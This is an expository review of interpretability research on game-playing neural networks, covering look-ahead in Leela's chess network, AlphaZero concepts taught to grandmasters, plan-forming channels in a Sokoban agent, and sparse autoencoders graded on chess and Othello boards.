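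The method also finds that the most influential features differ mostly from one candidate move to another. For the two most probable moves in a position, the 100 most influential features overlap by an average of 7%, measured as shared features divided by all features in either set. When the network is confident, the overlap is 1.6%. This fits Cruz's evidence that different lines are processed in parallel. But low overlap doesn't show that the network looks ahead along each line, because simple rules about different pieces would also involve different features.

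The replacement parts are only approximate. They account for more than 60% of the variation in the outputs they imitate, and the attention replacements do worst in the middle layers, where the earlier experiments found signs of look-ahead.

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, took another approach, using an older convolutional Leela network. From each starting position, Poupart followed a good line and a worse one and recorded the network's activations at a later position in each. The autoencoder splits its features into a common part c and a distinguishing part d. Besides the usual reconstruction error, its training minimises

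|c₁ − c₂| + |d₁ × d₂|

where 1 and 2 stand for the two lines. The first term makes the common features equal, and the second discourages any distinguishing feature from being active in both lines.

Some features looked meaningful, including one that seemed to respond to rook threats, but Poupart selected the examples by hand. A classifier that used the distinguishing features to tell good lines from worse ones had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of only 0.566. With the common features, which should carry no such information, it scored 0.537. The network also receives the later positions as input, so the method can show how it represents positions that a search would reach, but not whether it represents them when given only the starting position.

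### Look-ahead or many patterns?

The discussion under Jenner's post contains a good argument for the other reading, based on the same knight puzzle. A network could learn that a knight move to g6 is often strong when the king is on h8, g8 is covered and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn the exceptions, such as when a black knight guards h4 or a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check. This pattern also depends on h4, so overwriting h4 would damage it, and a probe might find the rook move there even though the network had never worked through the moves one by one.

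The two readings predict different behavior in new positions. Suppose no training game featured a bishop blocking this mate. A network with a general look-ahead procedure could combine what it had learned about bishops and checks to reject the sacrifice, while a network that had learned only the pattern would still recommend it. Look-ahead should also reuse the same parts of the network for many kinds of line, whereas a collection of patterns could use different parts for each.

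The evidence on reuse is mixed. L12H12 works in thousands of different puzzles and at several stages of a line, which is hard to reconcile with separate memorised tricks. But it mainly responds to one type of sequence, and the network seems to handle mates differently from other tactics. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle of a continuous range between the two.

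The effect of puzzle length also doesn't show whether BT4 calculates step by step or recognizes patterns. Without search, it solves 99.6% of mates in one, 89.0% of mates in three and 70.7% of mates in five. We would expect this decline in either case, because calculation gets harder with each move, and long patterns are rarer and have more exceptions.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* gives a small reason for caution about equating deeper layers with looking further ahead. It studies Maia-3, a network trained to imitate human players of different ratings rather than through self-play. When the researcher raised the rating the network was set to imitate, attention in deeper layers became more important for every type of move tested. The shift was about the same for mates in one, two and three.

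Leela probably represents some future moves and uses them, but mostly in familiar kinds of forcing lines. It is unclear how much this contributes to its strength. Jenner reports that the mechanisms are much less common in random positions, and that much of the network's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones.

A commenter on the post proposed an experiment that could distinguish look-ahead from reliance on patterns. A network would be trained both to choose moves and to predict forced mates, but one tactical motif would be left out of the mate-prediction examples. The network would still learn to play the motif. If it could look ahead, it could follow its own moves to the end and predict the mate. If it relied on patterns, it would have no example connecting the motif with mate. Jenner replied that learning about a narrow motif might transfer anyway, because both predictions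 would use the same network body, so the test would need to leave out a broad motif, such as all back-rank mates.

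## Teaching AlphaZero's chess ideas to grandmasters

Probes for known concepts, such as those McGrath and colleagues trained on AlphaZero, can only find ideas that somebody has already defined. An agent that plays better than any human may also have ideas that people lack. The usual example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second Go game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished the commentators, and almost all of them said that no human would play it. Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the engineers put the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game.

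In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's chess network for concepts and tested whether top players could learn them. *PNAS* published a revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2025. The paper defines a concept as a "unit of knowledge". A concept must help someone solve a task to count as knowledge, and it must leave out everything irrelevant to count as a unit. The method turns both requirements into calculations.

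### Separating good lines from worse ones

For a given position, the researchers take the line that AlphaZero's search prefers and a line that it rated lower or visited less. They run the network on every position in both lines and record the activations of one layer. Let z⁺(t) be the activations after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻(t) those after t moves of the inferior one. The researchers then look for a list of weights v, with one weight per activation:

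minimise |v| such that v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) for every t up to T

T is the length of the line, and |v| is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, as in the penalty for the AlphaZero probes. The method looks for a small set of activations whose weighted sum is at least as high at every step of the good line as at the same step of the bad one. The problem is convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall, and a computer can find it reliably.

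Taken literally, the formula has a useless answer, because a v made entirely of zeros satisfies every condition. Something has to exclude it, such as a rule that the good line must score higher by at least 1. Here is an invented example with that rule and a layer of only three activations:

| | Preferred line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 4, 1) | (2, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 0) |
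| After two moves | (2, 5, 2) | (3, 3, 1) | (−1, 2, 1) |

Only the second activation is higher in the preferred line both times. The smallest solution is v = (0, 0.5, 0), which gives the other two zero weight.

This version suits plans that build something up, such as more active pieces. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They skip pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also add inferior lines that branch off later, such as after the first or second move of the preferred line. Each added line puts more conditions on v, which makes it less likely that a v fits by chance.

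Many different choices of v can still satisfy these conditions. A ten-move line with several such branches gives only a few dozen conditions, while the main layer has 16,384 activations. Even a v that only tracked the network's evaluation of who is winning might satisfy them all, because the preferred line usually leads to a better evaluation. The method therefore produces many candidates and relies mostly on the later filters to choose among them.

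Schut and colleagues chose which layers to search by comparing AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. They ran the network on 17,184 positions from each source and counted the independent directions that the activations span (the rank). In layer 19, the last of the main body, the activations span 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. In the policy head, the numbers are 6,771 and 6,544. The raw inputs have almost the same rank, 728 and 730, so AlphaZero's positions aren't more varied to begin with. Schut and colleagues treat the extra directions as a sign of concepts that human games lack, though this is a rough sign at best, since a direction need not be a concept. Late layers are also a sensible place to look because Lomasov and colleagues found that human concepts fade in the deeper layers of another chess network.

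To avoid elementary ideas, the researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, enough for the stronger one to score about 61% against the other.

### Teaching a weaker network

The teachability filter keeps a concept only if another agent can learn it from examples. The examples, called prototypes, are new positions where the same v separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. AlphaZero is the teacher, and the student is one of its own earlier checkpoints, which understands chess but shouldn't know the concept yet. To check this, the researchers measure how often the two policies agree on N prototypes:

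overlap = (number of prototypes on which both rank the same move first) / N

They pick the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2. They then train it on some of the prototypes to minimise

loss = Σ KL( π_teacher, π_student )

where the sum runs over the training prototypes and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of difference that SARFA uses. Finally, they measure the overlap again on prototypes that the student hasn't seen. If it has risen, the student has learned something that carries over to new positions.

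For the concepts shown in the paper, a student checkpoint from step 16,000 was trained for 50 passes through a small set of prototypes. It then agreed with the teacher as often as a checkpoint that had gone through 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. As a control, the researchers trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less.

The result is harder to interpret because the student that trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than the student that trained on random positions. The prototypes therefore seem to be good general training material, and part of what they teach may be unrelated to the particular concept.

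This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, which is unsurprising if most of them fitted a single position by coincidence.

### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

The novelty filter asks whether v fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones. The researchers first compute the main directions along which the activations vary in each set of games. Call these h₁, h₂, … for the human games and a₁, a₂, … for AlphaZero's. They then try to rebuild v from the first k directions of each set:

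novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

The weights βᵢ and γᵢ make each weighted sum as close to v as possible, so each term is the part of v that remains unexplained. If the human directions leave 0.30 unexplained and AlphaZero's leave 0.22, the novelty score is 0.08. A concept passes if its score is positive for every k tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. At these rates, 24 of 1,000 candidates would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

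The filter runs human games through AlphaZero's own network and checks which directions turn up, so it doesn't measure what human players know. Grandmasters might know an idea well but rarely get to play it because their opponents avoid the positions where it works. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is partly subjective. They add that any description in words will make a concept sound familiar, since the words already have meanings.

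### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

For the last test, Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles and in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, and no two players had the same set.

1. In phase 1, the players solved puzzles without help, which gave a baseline.
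2. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles again with the lines that AlphaZero had calculated.
3. In phase 3, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. Puzzles were randomly assigned to phase 1 or phase 3. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved in phase 1 | Solved in phase 3 |
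|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four grandmasters improved. Together, they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%), and the first player accounts for almost half of the extra solutions.

Results improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and worsened for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, which is too small. Since the changes are whole numbers of puzzles, an average of 0.85 with this breakdown implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, so it probably isn't pure luck, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests. A cruder check gives a similar impression. If each of the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to go up or down,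 eight or more would have gone up about 5% of the time.

The players liked the puzzles. They called the ideas "clever", "something new" and "not natural". One found the positions very complicated. After seeing the solution, a player said the idea was nice but hard to spot.

### A queen sacrifice that depends on one pawn

In one of the published puzzles, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3 on White's ninth move, which develops a piece and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 instead. Black moves a pawn to h6 to chase it away, and the bishop retreats to e3. If Black castles next in both lines, the two positions are identical except that the pawn is on h6 in AlphaZero's line.

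AlphaZero's line shows what the detour is for:

- White's knight captures on d4, and a black pawn takes it back.
- White's queen takes that pawn. Black's knight moves to g4, which leaves the queen open to capture by a bishop.
- White lets the queen go and captures the knight. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop from e3 recaptures.

White has given up a queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6. The pawn on h6 has left Black's king exposed, so White has the better game even without a quick mate and goes on developing pieces. The same sacrifice loses if there is no pawn on h6.

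Schut and colleagues think the novelty is in combining two old ideas, provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, for a long-term advantage. A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move to d2 and many moves later sacrifices a pawn by pushing it to b4, although White's king on b1 needs the shelter. The grandmaster missed the idea in both puzzles, but scored 2 of 4 on this concept in phase 3, up from 0 of 4 in phase 1.

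Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic and preventive goals, often by placing pieces better, but that would fit a great deal of grandmaster chess. They try to narrow it down with a graph that links v to concepts that already have labels. The graph links it to space and to recapturing pieces. Both make sense for these puzzles, but a player couldn't work out from either one when to move the bishop to g5.

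### Did the players learn the concepts?

The players clearly found more of AlphaZero's moves in phase 3 than in phase 1. Learning the concepts is only one of several possible reasons.

Each phase had only about four puzzles per concept, so a few easier ones in phase 3 could produce much of the gain. The puzzles were drawn at random, so any such difference in difficulty would be due to chance, but chance has a large effect with so few puzzles. Schut and colleagues also mention that overthinking may have affected individual answers.

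Practice is a more serious problem. In phase 2, the players saw a dozen or more solutions, many of them quiet or strange-looking moves. Anyone would learn from this that the natural move is probably wrong, and could then score better in phase 3 without having grasped the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that players of this level look for non-obvious ideas all the time. That is a fair point, but these players had solved only a quarter of the puzzles in phase 1, so a hint about the general type of answer could have helped even them.

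A control group would have dealt with most of this. Some players could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions before taking the same phase 3 test, as the student network did in its control. With only four players, each could instead have taken a few extra puzzles for a concept they hadn't studied. If they improved on those too, the gain would be general. The paper calls the study a proof of concept and says a larger one is needed for statistical conclusions. It includes all the puzzles, so other researchers could run the control with other strong players, even though AlphaZero's code and games remain private.

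Even if a larger study confirmed the gain, it wouldn't show that the players had the same idea as the network. They gave moves and comments, and a player can arrive at AlphaZero's move through different reasoning. A better test would use the queen sacrifice, showing each player the position with the pawn on h6 and the position without it, in random order. A player who has understood the idea will give up the queen only when the pawn is on h6, while one who has merely learned that AlphaZero tends to sacrifice pieces may do so in both positions.

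The direction v separates good lines from bad ones, but the researchers didn't test whether altering the activations along v would change which move AlphaZero chooses. As with the probes, the network may contain the direction without using it.

### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Go players had been learning from superhuman programs for years without anyone examining the programs' activations. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move by having a strong Go program compare the chance of winning after it with the chance after the program's own choice. Professionals' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. Professionals also played more moves that broke with earlier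 games, and these new moves were good more often than such moves had been before.

This study has no control group either, and a professional who memorises a program's opening moves will score well on its measure even without understanding them. The grandmaster study also favours imitation, because it defined AlphaZero's move as the correct answer. But the Go evidence covers a whole profession in real games, and it is hard to think of another change at the right time that could have had such an effect.

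Chess players have also learned from AlphaZero by studying its games, with the help of books such as *Game Changer*. The main advantage of using the activations is probably that they help sort AlphaZero's moves. AlphaZero can produce any number of surprising moves, and a player who studies them one at a time has to guess which ones belong together. The concept directions group them in advance, and the filters discard groups that even another network can't learn from. The study lacked a control to measure whether sorted puzzles teach people better than unsorted ones.

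### Been Kim's case for learning from machines

Been Kim of Google DeepMind, the last author of the grandmaster study, sees it as part of a larger programme. In November 2026, *MIT Technology Review* printed an excerpt about this work from a book by the reporter Grace Huckins. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises the excerpt and reports that Kim has redirected her interpretability research towards teaching people at least some of what a network knows.

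The approach borrows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", which is what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. This explains the choice of players, since an idea just beyond a world champion would be far out of reach for an amateur. It also explains the use of puzzles, because nobody has words for the new concepts, but strong players are used to picking up patterns from examples.

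According to Newsroom America, Huckins thinks the grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood some of the ideas explicitly, but that it is difficult to judge how completely. Science has no obvious equivalent of the chess puzzle, and scientists would be unlikely to accept a method they couldn't fully explain to their colleagues. Mario Krenn, a Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, probably in the near future. He finds that unacceptable, but thinks new tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Kim has a personal reason to try, because she wants her young children to be able to become experts in something and have the satisfaction of understanding it deeply.

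The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's lines but couldn't test alternatives. An obvious next step for chess, which Schut and colleagues suggest, is to let players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies. The player who put the bishop on e3 could then have played on, tried the queen sacrifice without the pawn on h6, and found out why it fails.

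## A Sokoban agent that forms plans

Leela's look-ahead has to fit into a single pass through its network, but an agent for the puzzle game Sokoban can keep a plan in memory and work on it over several moves. The plan is also laid out on the squares of the board, which makes it unusually easy to follow.

### The puzzle and the agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner is stuck for good. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable, though the player may not run into the problem until much later. The levels in this research are 8×8 grids inside a border of walls, with four boxes and four targets. The agent gets 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, gets 10 for finishing the level and loses a small amount for every step.

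*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). Sokoban has no opponent, so the agent practised on 900,000 computer-generated levels instead of playing against itself. It is "model-free", meaning it has no built-in model for predicting what a move will do, and it has no external search like AlphaZero's. It still solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, compared with 84% for an agent with a built-in model.

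The network has three convolutional layers with memory, which keep their activations from one move to the next. Before each move, it runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. Each layer has 32 channels, so there are 96 in total to inspect. The whole network has 1.29 million weights, compared with Leela's 109 million. It plays a hard game well, yet it is small enough for researchers to attempt a full account of its algorithm.

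### Extra time before the first move

The first sign of planning came from the agent's behaviour. Guez and colleagues made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the network more ticks to process the same board. The agent then solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the agent and found a similar gain of 4.7% with six extra steps. In the levels it solved only with these steps, the agent would otherwise have pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

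The agent also delays without being forced to, sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its score. Most of these circles start within the first five steps of a level, and forcing the agent to wait for six steps removes about three quarters of the early ones. Taufeeque and colleagues then trained versions of the agent that received a smaller penalty for waiting than for walking. These versions replaced many of the circling steps with waiting, which suggests that the agent does most of its circling to gain computing time.

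In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) built levels that a hasty move can make unsolvable. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point but blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no waiting steps with two-square corridors, two steps with ten-square corridors, and three with fourteen-square corridors.

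This result is consistent with the agent building a plan backward from the end of the corridor. But any information takes longer to cross a longer corridor in a convolutional network, so the agent could instead be using a rule about blocked corridors whose inputs take time to arrive. Researchers had to look inside the network to distinguish the two explanations.

### Reading a plan from the activations

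Bush and colleagues trained probes for two concepts on every square of the board:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. These labels describe the agent's future behaviour, so the researchers can only assign them after the level is over. A probe's only input is g, one layer's 32 activations for one square. The probe has a separate list of weights w(k) for each value k and predicts the value with the highest w(k) · g.

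The researchers scored the probes by F1 instead of accuracy, because "never" is the right answer for most squares and a probe could get high accuracy by always predicting it. For the four box directions, probes on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93. Probes given only the raw contents of the square and its eight neighbours scored 0.40 to 0.42. The network has therefore brought information from elsewhere on the board to the square where it matters. Probes for the agent's own steps scored somewhat lower, at 0.80 to 0.84 in the last layer.

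Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". Probes for the move a given number of steps ahead did only a little better than probes on the raw board, even though they took a whole layer as input. The network seems to store its plan more as directions tied to squares on the board.

Drawing these arrows after each tick shows how a plan develops. Paths grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, until they meet. In some levels, the network first plans a short route that would block the agent's way, then replaces it with a longer one. In others, it plans to push two boxes to the same target, then redirects one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed to go around it. When removing a wall opened a shortcut, the plan changed in only some levels.

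These are selected examples from levels designed to make plans visible, so they don't show how often the network corrects a bad plan. A broader test used 1,000 levels in which the agent had to wait for five steps. The probes' predictions became steadily more accurate over the 15 ticks in those steps, as we would expect if the network was improving its plan.

### Writing a different plan

A readable plan might still have no influence on the moves, a possibility that the Hex study left open. Bush and colleagues tested it by altering the plan. To mark a square with direction k, they added the probe's weights for k to the activations there:

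new g = g + w(k)

The researchers built 200 levels where the agent can walk either a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 where it can push a box along either a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers marked the squares of the short route "never" and put one arrow at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random lists of numbers of similar size.

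| Layer altered | Long walk | Random control | Long push | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random controls succeed surprisingly often, and their results vary widely from one random list to another. Apparently, disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The real interventions are still far more reliable, especially in the last layer. They also do more than force a single move, because the researchers marked only the first square of the long route and the network computed the rest.

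The same method can help the agent. In another 200 corridor levels, the agent solved none without extra time. Adding an arrow that pointed into the corridor, or one that moved the first box out of the way, let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed.

The effects are weaker in ordinary difficult levels. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tried to change single moves with a more precise way of editing the activations. Editing the box plan changed the move as intended in 49.3% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted any success that didn't leave a box obviously stuck. Editing the agent's planned steps worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous count. One likely reason is that they changed one square at a time, so the rest of the plan contradicted the edit. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually returned to a better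 plan.

### Channels that hold the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025) inspected all 96 channels of the 2024 network and found that they could read the plan without a probe, because many channels each represent one direction. If a "box down" channel is active on a square, the agent will push a box down from that square at some point.

| Channels | Number |
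|---|---|
| Box movements in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movements in one direction | 10 |
| Movements in several directions | 29 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

The first three rows are the path channels, 59 in all. To test whether they store the plan, the researchers erased the values that a set of channels carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels this way lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of the difference comes from erasing more channels, but erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%.

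Each direction has several channels, partly because two boxes may cross the same square at different times. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover pushes up to about 50 steps away. Once the first box has passed, information about the second push moves from a long-term channel to a short-term one.

Editing the channels directly also changed the agent's moves more reliably than editing through probes. For the agent's own movements, the success rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

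### One small level, step by step

The network builds these paths with its convolution weights, which pass activation from each square to its neighbours. The following example is a small level based on one in the 2025 study, with invented coordinates and numbers. The board is 7×7, with columns A to G, rows 1 to 7, and walls around the edge and on D4, C2 and F5. The agent is on B6, the box on C5 and the target on E3. The agent can push the box down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice, and both routes are equally long.

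| Stage | Active in "box down" | Active in "box right" |
|---|---|---|
| Paths start at the box and target | C5, E4 | C5, D3 |
| Paths extend | C5, C4, E5, E4 | C5, D5, C3, D3 |
| One route wins | C5, C4 | C3, D3 |

To start a plan, the weights that read the board activate both directions on the box's square, C5. They also activate the squares from which a final push would reach the target, E4 (pushing down) and D3 (pushing right).

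**Extending.** A box pushed down from C5 lands on C4, where it may need another push down, so one set of weights copies activation in the "down" channel from C5 to C4. Another set works backward. If the last push is to the right from D3, the box may have come from C3, so these weights spread activation in the "right" channel from D3 to C3. Weaker weights connect different directions, carrying activation from "down" on C4 to "right" on C3, where the box would have to turn. Both routes are now complete.

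On their own, the same weights would extend the rightward path past the target and the downward path into the wall on C2. Signals from the target and the wall add negative values at those squares, which cancel the extension.

**Choosing.** "Down" and "right" are both active on C5, but the agent can't push the box both ways. Each short-term channel strengthens itself and weakens its rivals on the same square. A simplified version of the update might be

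new down = 1.3 × down − 0.4 × right

new right = 1.1 × right − 0.4 × down

If both start at 0.5, "down" rises to 0.63 after four updates and "right" falls to −0.15. The tie breaks because "down" strengthens itself slightly more, as it does in the real network. The rest of the losing route then fades too. In the researchers' own level, both routes were visible after the first tick, and the network had settled on one by its second step. When they removed the weights through which the two directions inhibit each other, both routes stayed active.

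To push the box down from C5, the agent has to stand on C6 and step down. The agent channels copy the box plan, shifted by one square in this way, and add a path from the agent to the box. Other channels pick out the next step, here from B6 to C6, and spread it across the whole board, where the policy head reads it.

### Dropping a path that fails

Suppose there is also a wall on D3, so the box can't turn right after moving down. The wall produces a negative value in the "right" channel. The weights that extend paths also spread negative values, so this value travels back through C3 and C4 to C5. There it weakens "down", so "right" ends up stronger.

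Taufeeque and colleagues observed this kind of backtracking on a 20×20 board. A path growing backward from the target ran into a wall, negative activation spread back along it to an earlier fork, and another branch grew from there until it met the path from the box. When the researchers forced the activations at the wall positive, the network kept the bad path and planned to push the box through the wall.

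They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. Negative values in short-term channels also come from competition between directions, so the test is less clean there. For plans further ahead, this is good evidence that negative activation causes the backtracking.

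### Making the agent solve larger levels

The agent trained only on 10×10 boards, including the border, and its output layers accept no other size. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with a small probe for the next move, so the rest of the network could run on larger boards. It solved some of them, but it failed on simple zigzag corridors whenever the board was 16×16 or larger, even with extra time.

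Activation in the path channels fades as a path grows, so on large boards the plan dies out after 10 to 15 squares. For example, if each extension kept 85% of the activation, only 9% would be left after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the 85% to 102%, so the activation would no longer fade.

Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2. Without retraining, the agent then solved zigzag levels of up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of the backtracking level. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40×40 board as 1.4, but its appendix reports success with 1.2 and shows a plan stuck in a loop at 1.4, with chaotic activations around it. Few interpretability studies have used an explanation to repair a failure in this way. However, the useful range of factors is narrow, and the agent still fails on even larger boards.

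### How much of the algorithm is explained

The main parts of the account fit together, and interventions support most of them. The researchers trained four more networks from different random starts. All four had path channels and similar extension weights, and most had competition between directions. The mechanism therefore depends less on the particular training run than AlphaZero's choice of openings did. In the main network, the competition between directions appeared after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

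However, the labels describe the channels only roughly. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from the objects on the board and the agent's future moves. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.66 for box-movement channels, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and 0.51 for agent-movement channels. They regard these figures as lower bounds because the prediction ignores rejected plans and gradual changes in activation.

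The account also can't predict some of the agent's decisions. To save steps, the agent may push one box part of the way, move another, and then return to the first, but nobody has found how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. A strict test of whether the account is complete would be to write the algorithm it describes as ordinary code and count how often that code makes the same moves as the agent on new levels.

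### Does the agent plan?

In reinforcement learning, planning usually means using an explicit model of the environment to compare the consequences of actions. AlphaZero's search does this using the rules of the game as its model. By that definition, a model-free agent can't plan, regardless of what its network computes.

Guez and colleagues preferred to judge whether an agent plans by its behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data, and improve when given more time. Their agent did all three, but it could still have been following learned rules that happen to have the same effects.

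Bush and colleagues require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. The probes and interventions are strong evidence that the agent forms plans and that these plans influence its actions. The evidence for evaluation was weaker, consisting mainly of selected examples of plans changing for the better. The backtracking experiments fill much of this gap by showing how an obstacle at the end of a path leads the network to discard that path. The extension weights also encode where a box will land after a push, so the network has in effect learned part of a model of the game.

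By this definition, the agent plans, but it is harder to say whether it searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no sign of a separate value for each plan, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search in this sense. In later work, they found competing paths and a mechanism for choosing between them, but the choice is not based on predicted reward.

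The agent normally takes short routes because they connect first, and nothing in the path channels represents their length. In one experiment, researchers started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. Each needed two more squares to reach the target. The shorter route was better because each step loses points, but the network chose the longer one, whose activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route needed three more squares, the network chose the shorter one.

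The 2025 paper nevertheless describes the activations as similar to a value function and calls the agent a mesa-optimiser, a term for a trained network that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. That seems too strong. The network does look for a workable route from each box to a target and drops routes that fail. But the goal is built into the weights that start paths at boxes and targets, and the experiments don't show that the network could use the same process to pursue a different goal.

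## From small games to larger agents

Researchers often justify work on game-playing networks as preparation for larger agents, such as language models that write code and operate software. This justification combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that tools such as probes, patching and sparse autoencoders also work outside games. The second is that findings carry over, so if a chess network looks ahead, a larger agent probably does too. The third is that a method that does better on a board game is a better method in general.

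### The board as an answer key

Sparse autoencoders are hard to grade because nobody has a list of the features they should find. Researchers usually rely on indirect measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the activations and how few features it needs. In a board game, researchers can get part of the list from the position. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used this partial list to grade more than 500 autoencoders for chess and as many for Othello.

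Two small language models, one for Othello and one for chess, learned to predict the next move in the written record of a game. Neither was trained with reinforcement learning. The Othello model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, so its training didn't favor good play, and the chess model learned from 16 million human games. The input lists only the moves, so the models have to infer where the pieces are.

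*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the evidence that the Othello model represents the board internally. Probes recovered the whole board from the model's activations, and when researchers edited this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Those probes were non-linear and might have computed the board themselves, but later researchers also recovered the board with linear probes.

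Karvonen and colleagues described each position by yes/no properties, such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and Othello has 128. They counted a feature as "on" when its activation passed a chosen fraction of its maximum. Its precision for a property is the share of its "on" positions that have the property, and its recall is the share of positions with the property where it is on. The F1 score combines the two:

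F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

**Coverage** is the average, over all properties, of the best F1 score that any single feature achieves for each property. **Board reconstruction** is the F1 score of a board assembled from the active features that are at least 95% precise for some property.

Suppose a feature is on in 100 positions, 96 of which have a white knight on f3, and that 400 positions in total have a white knight there. The precision is 0.96, the recall 0.24 and the F1 only 0.38. The feature adds little to coverage but is useful for reconstruction, because other features can account for the remaining 304 positions.

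| Score | Autoencoder, untrained network | Autoencoder, trained network | Linear probe, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
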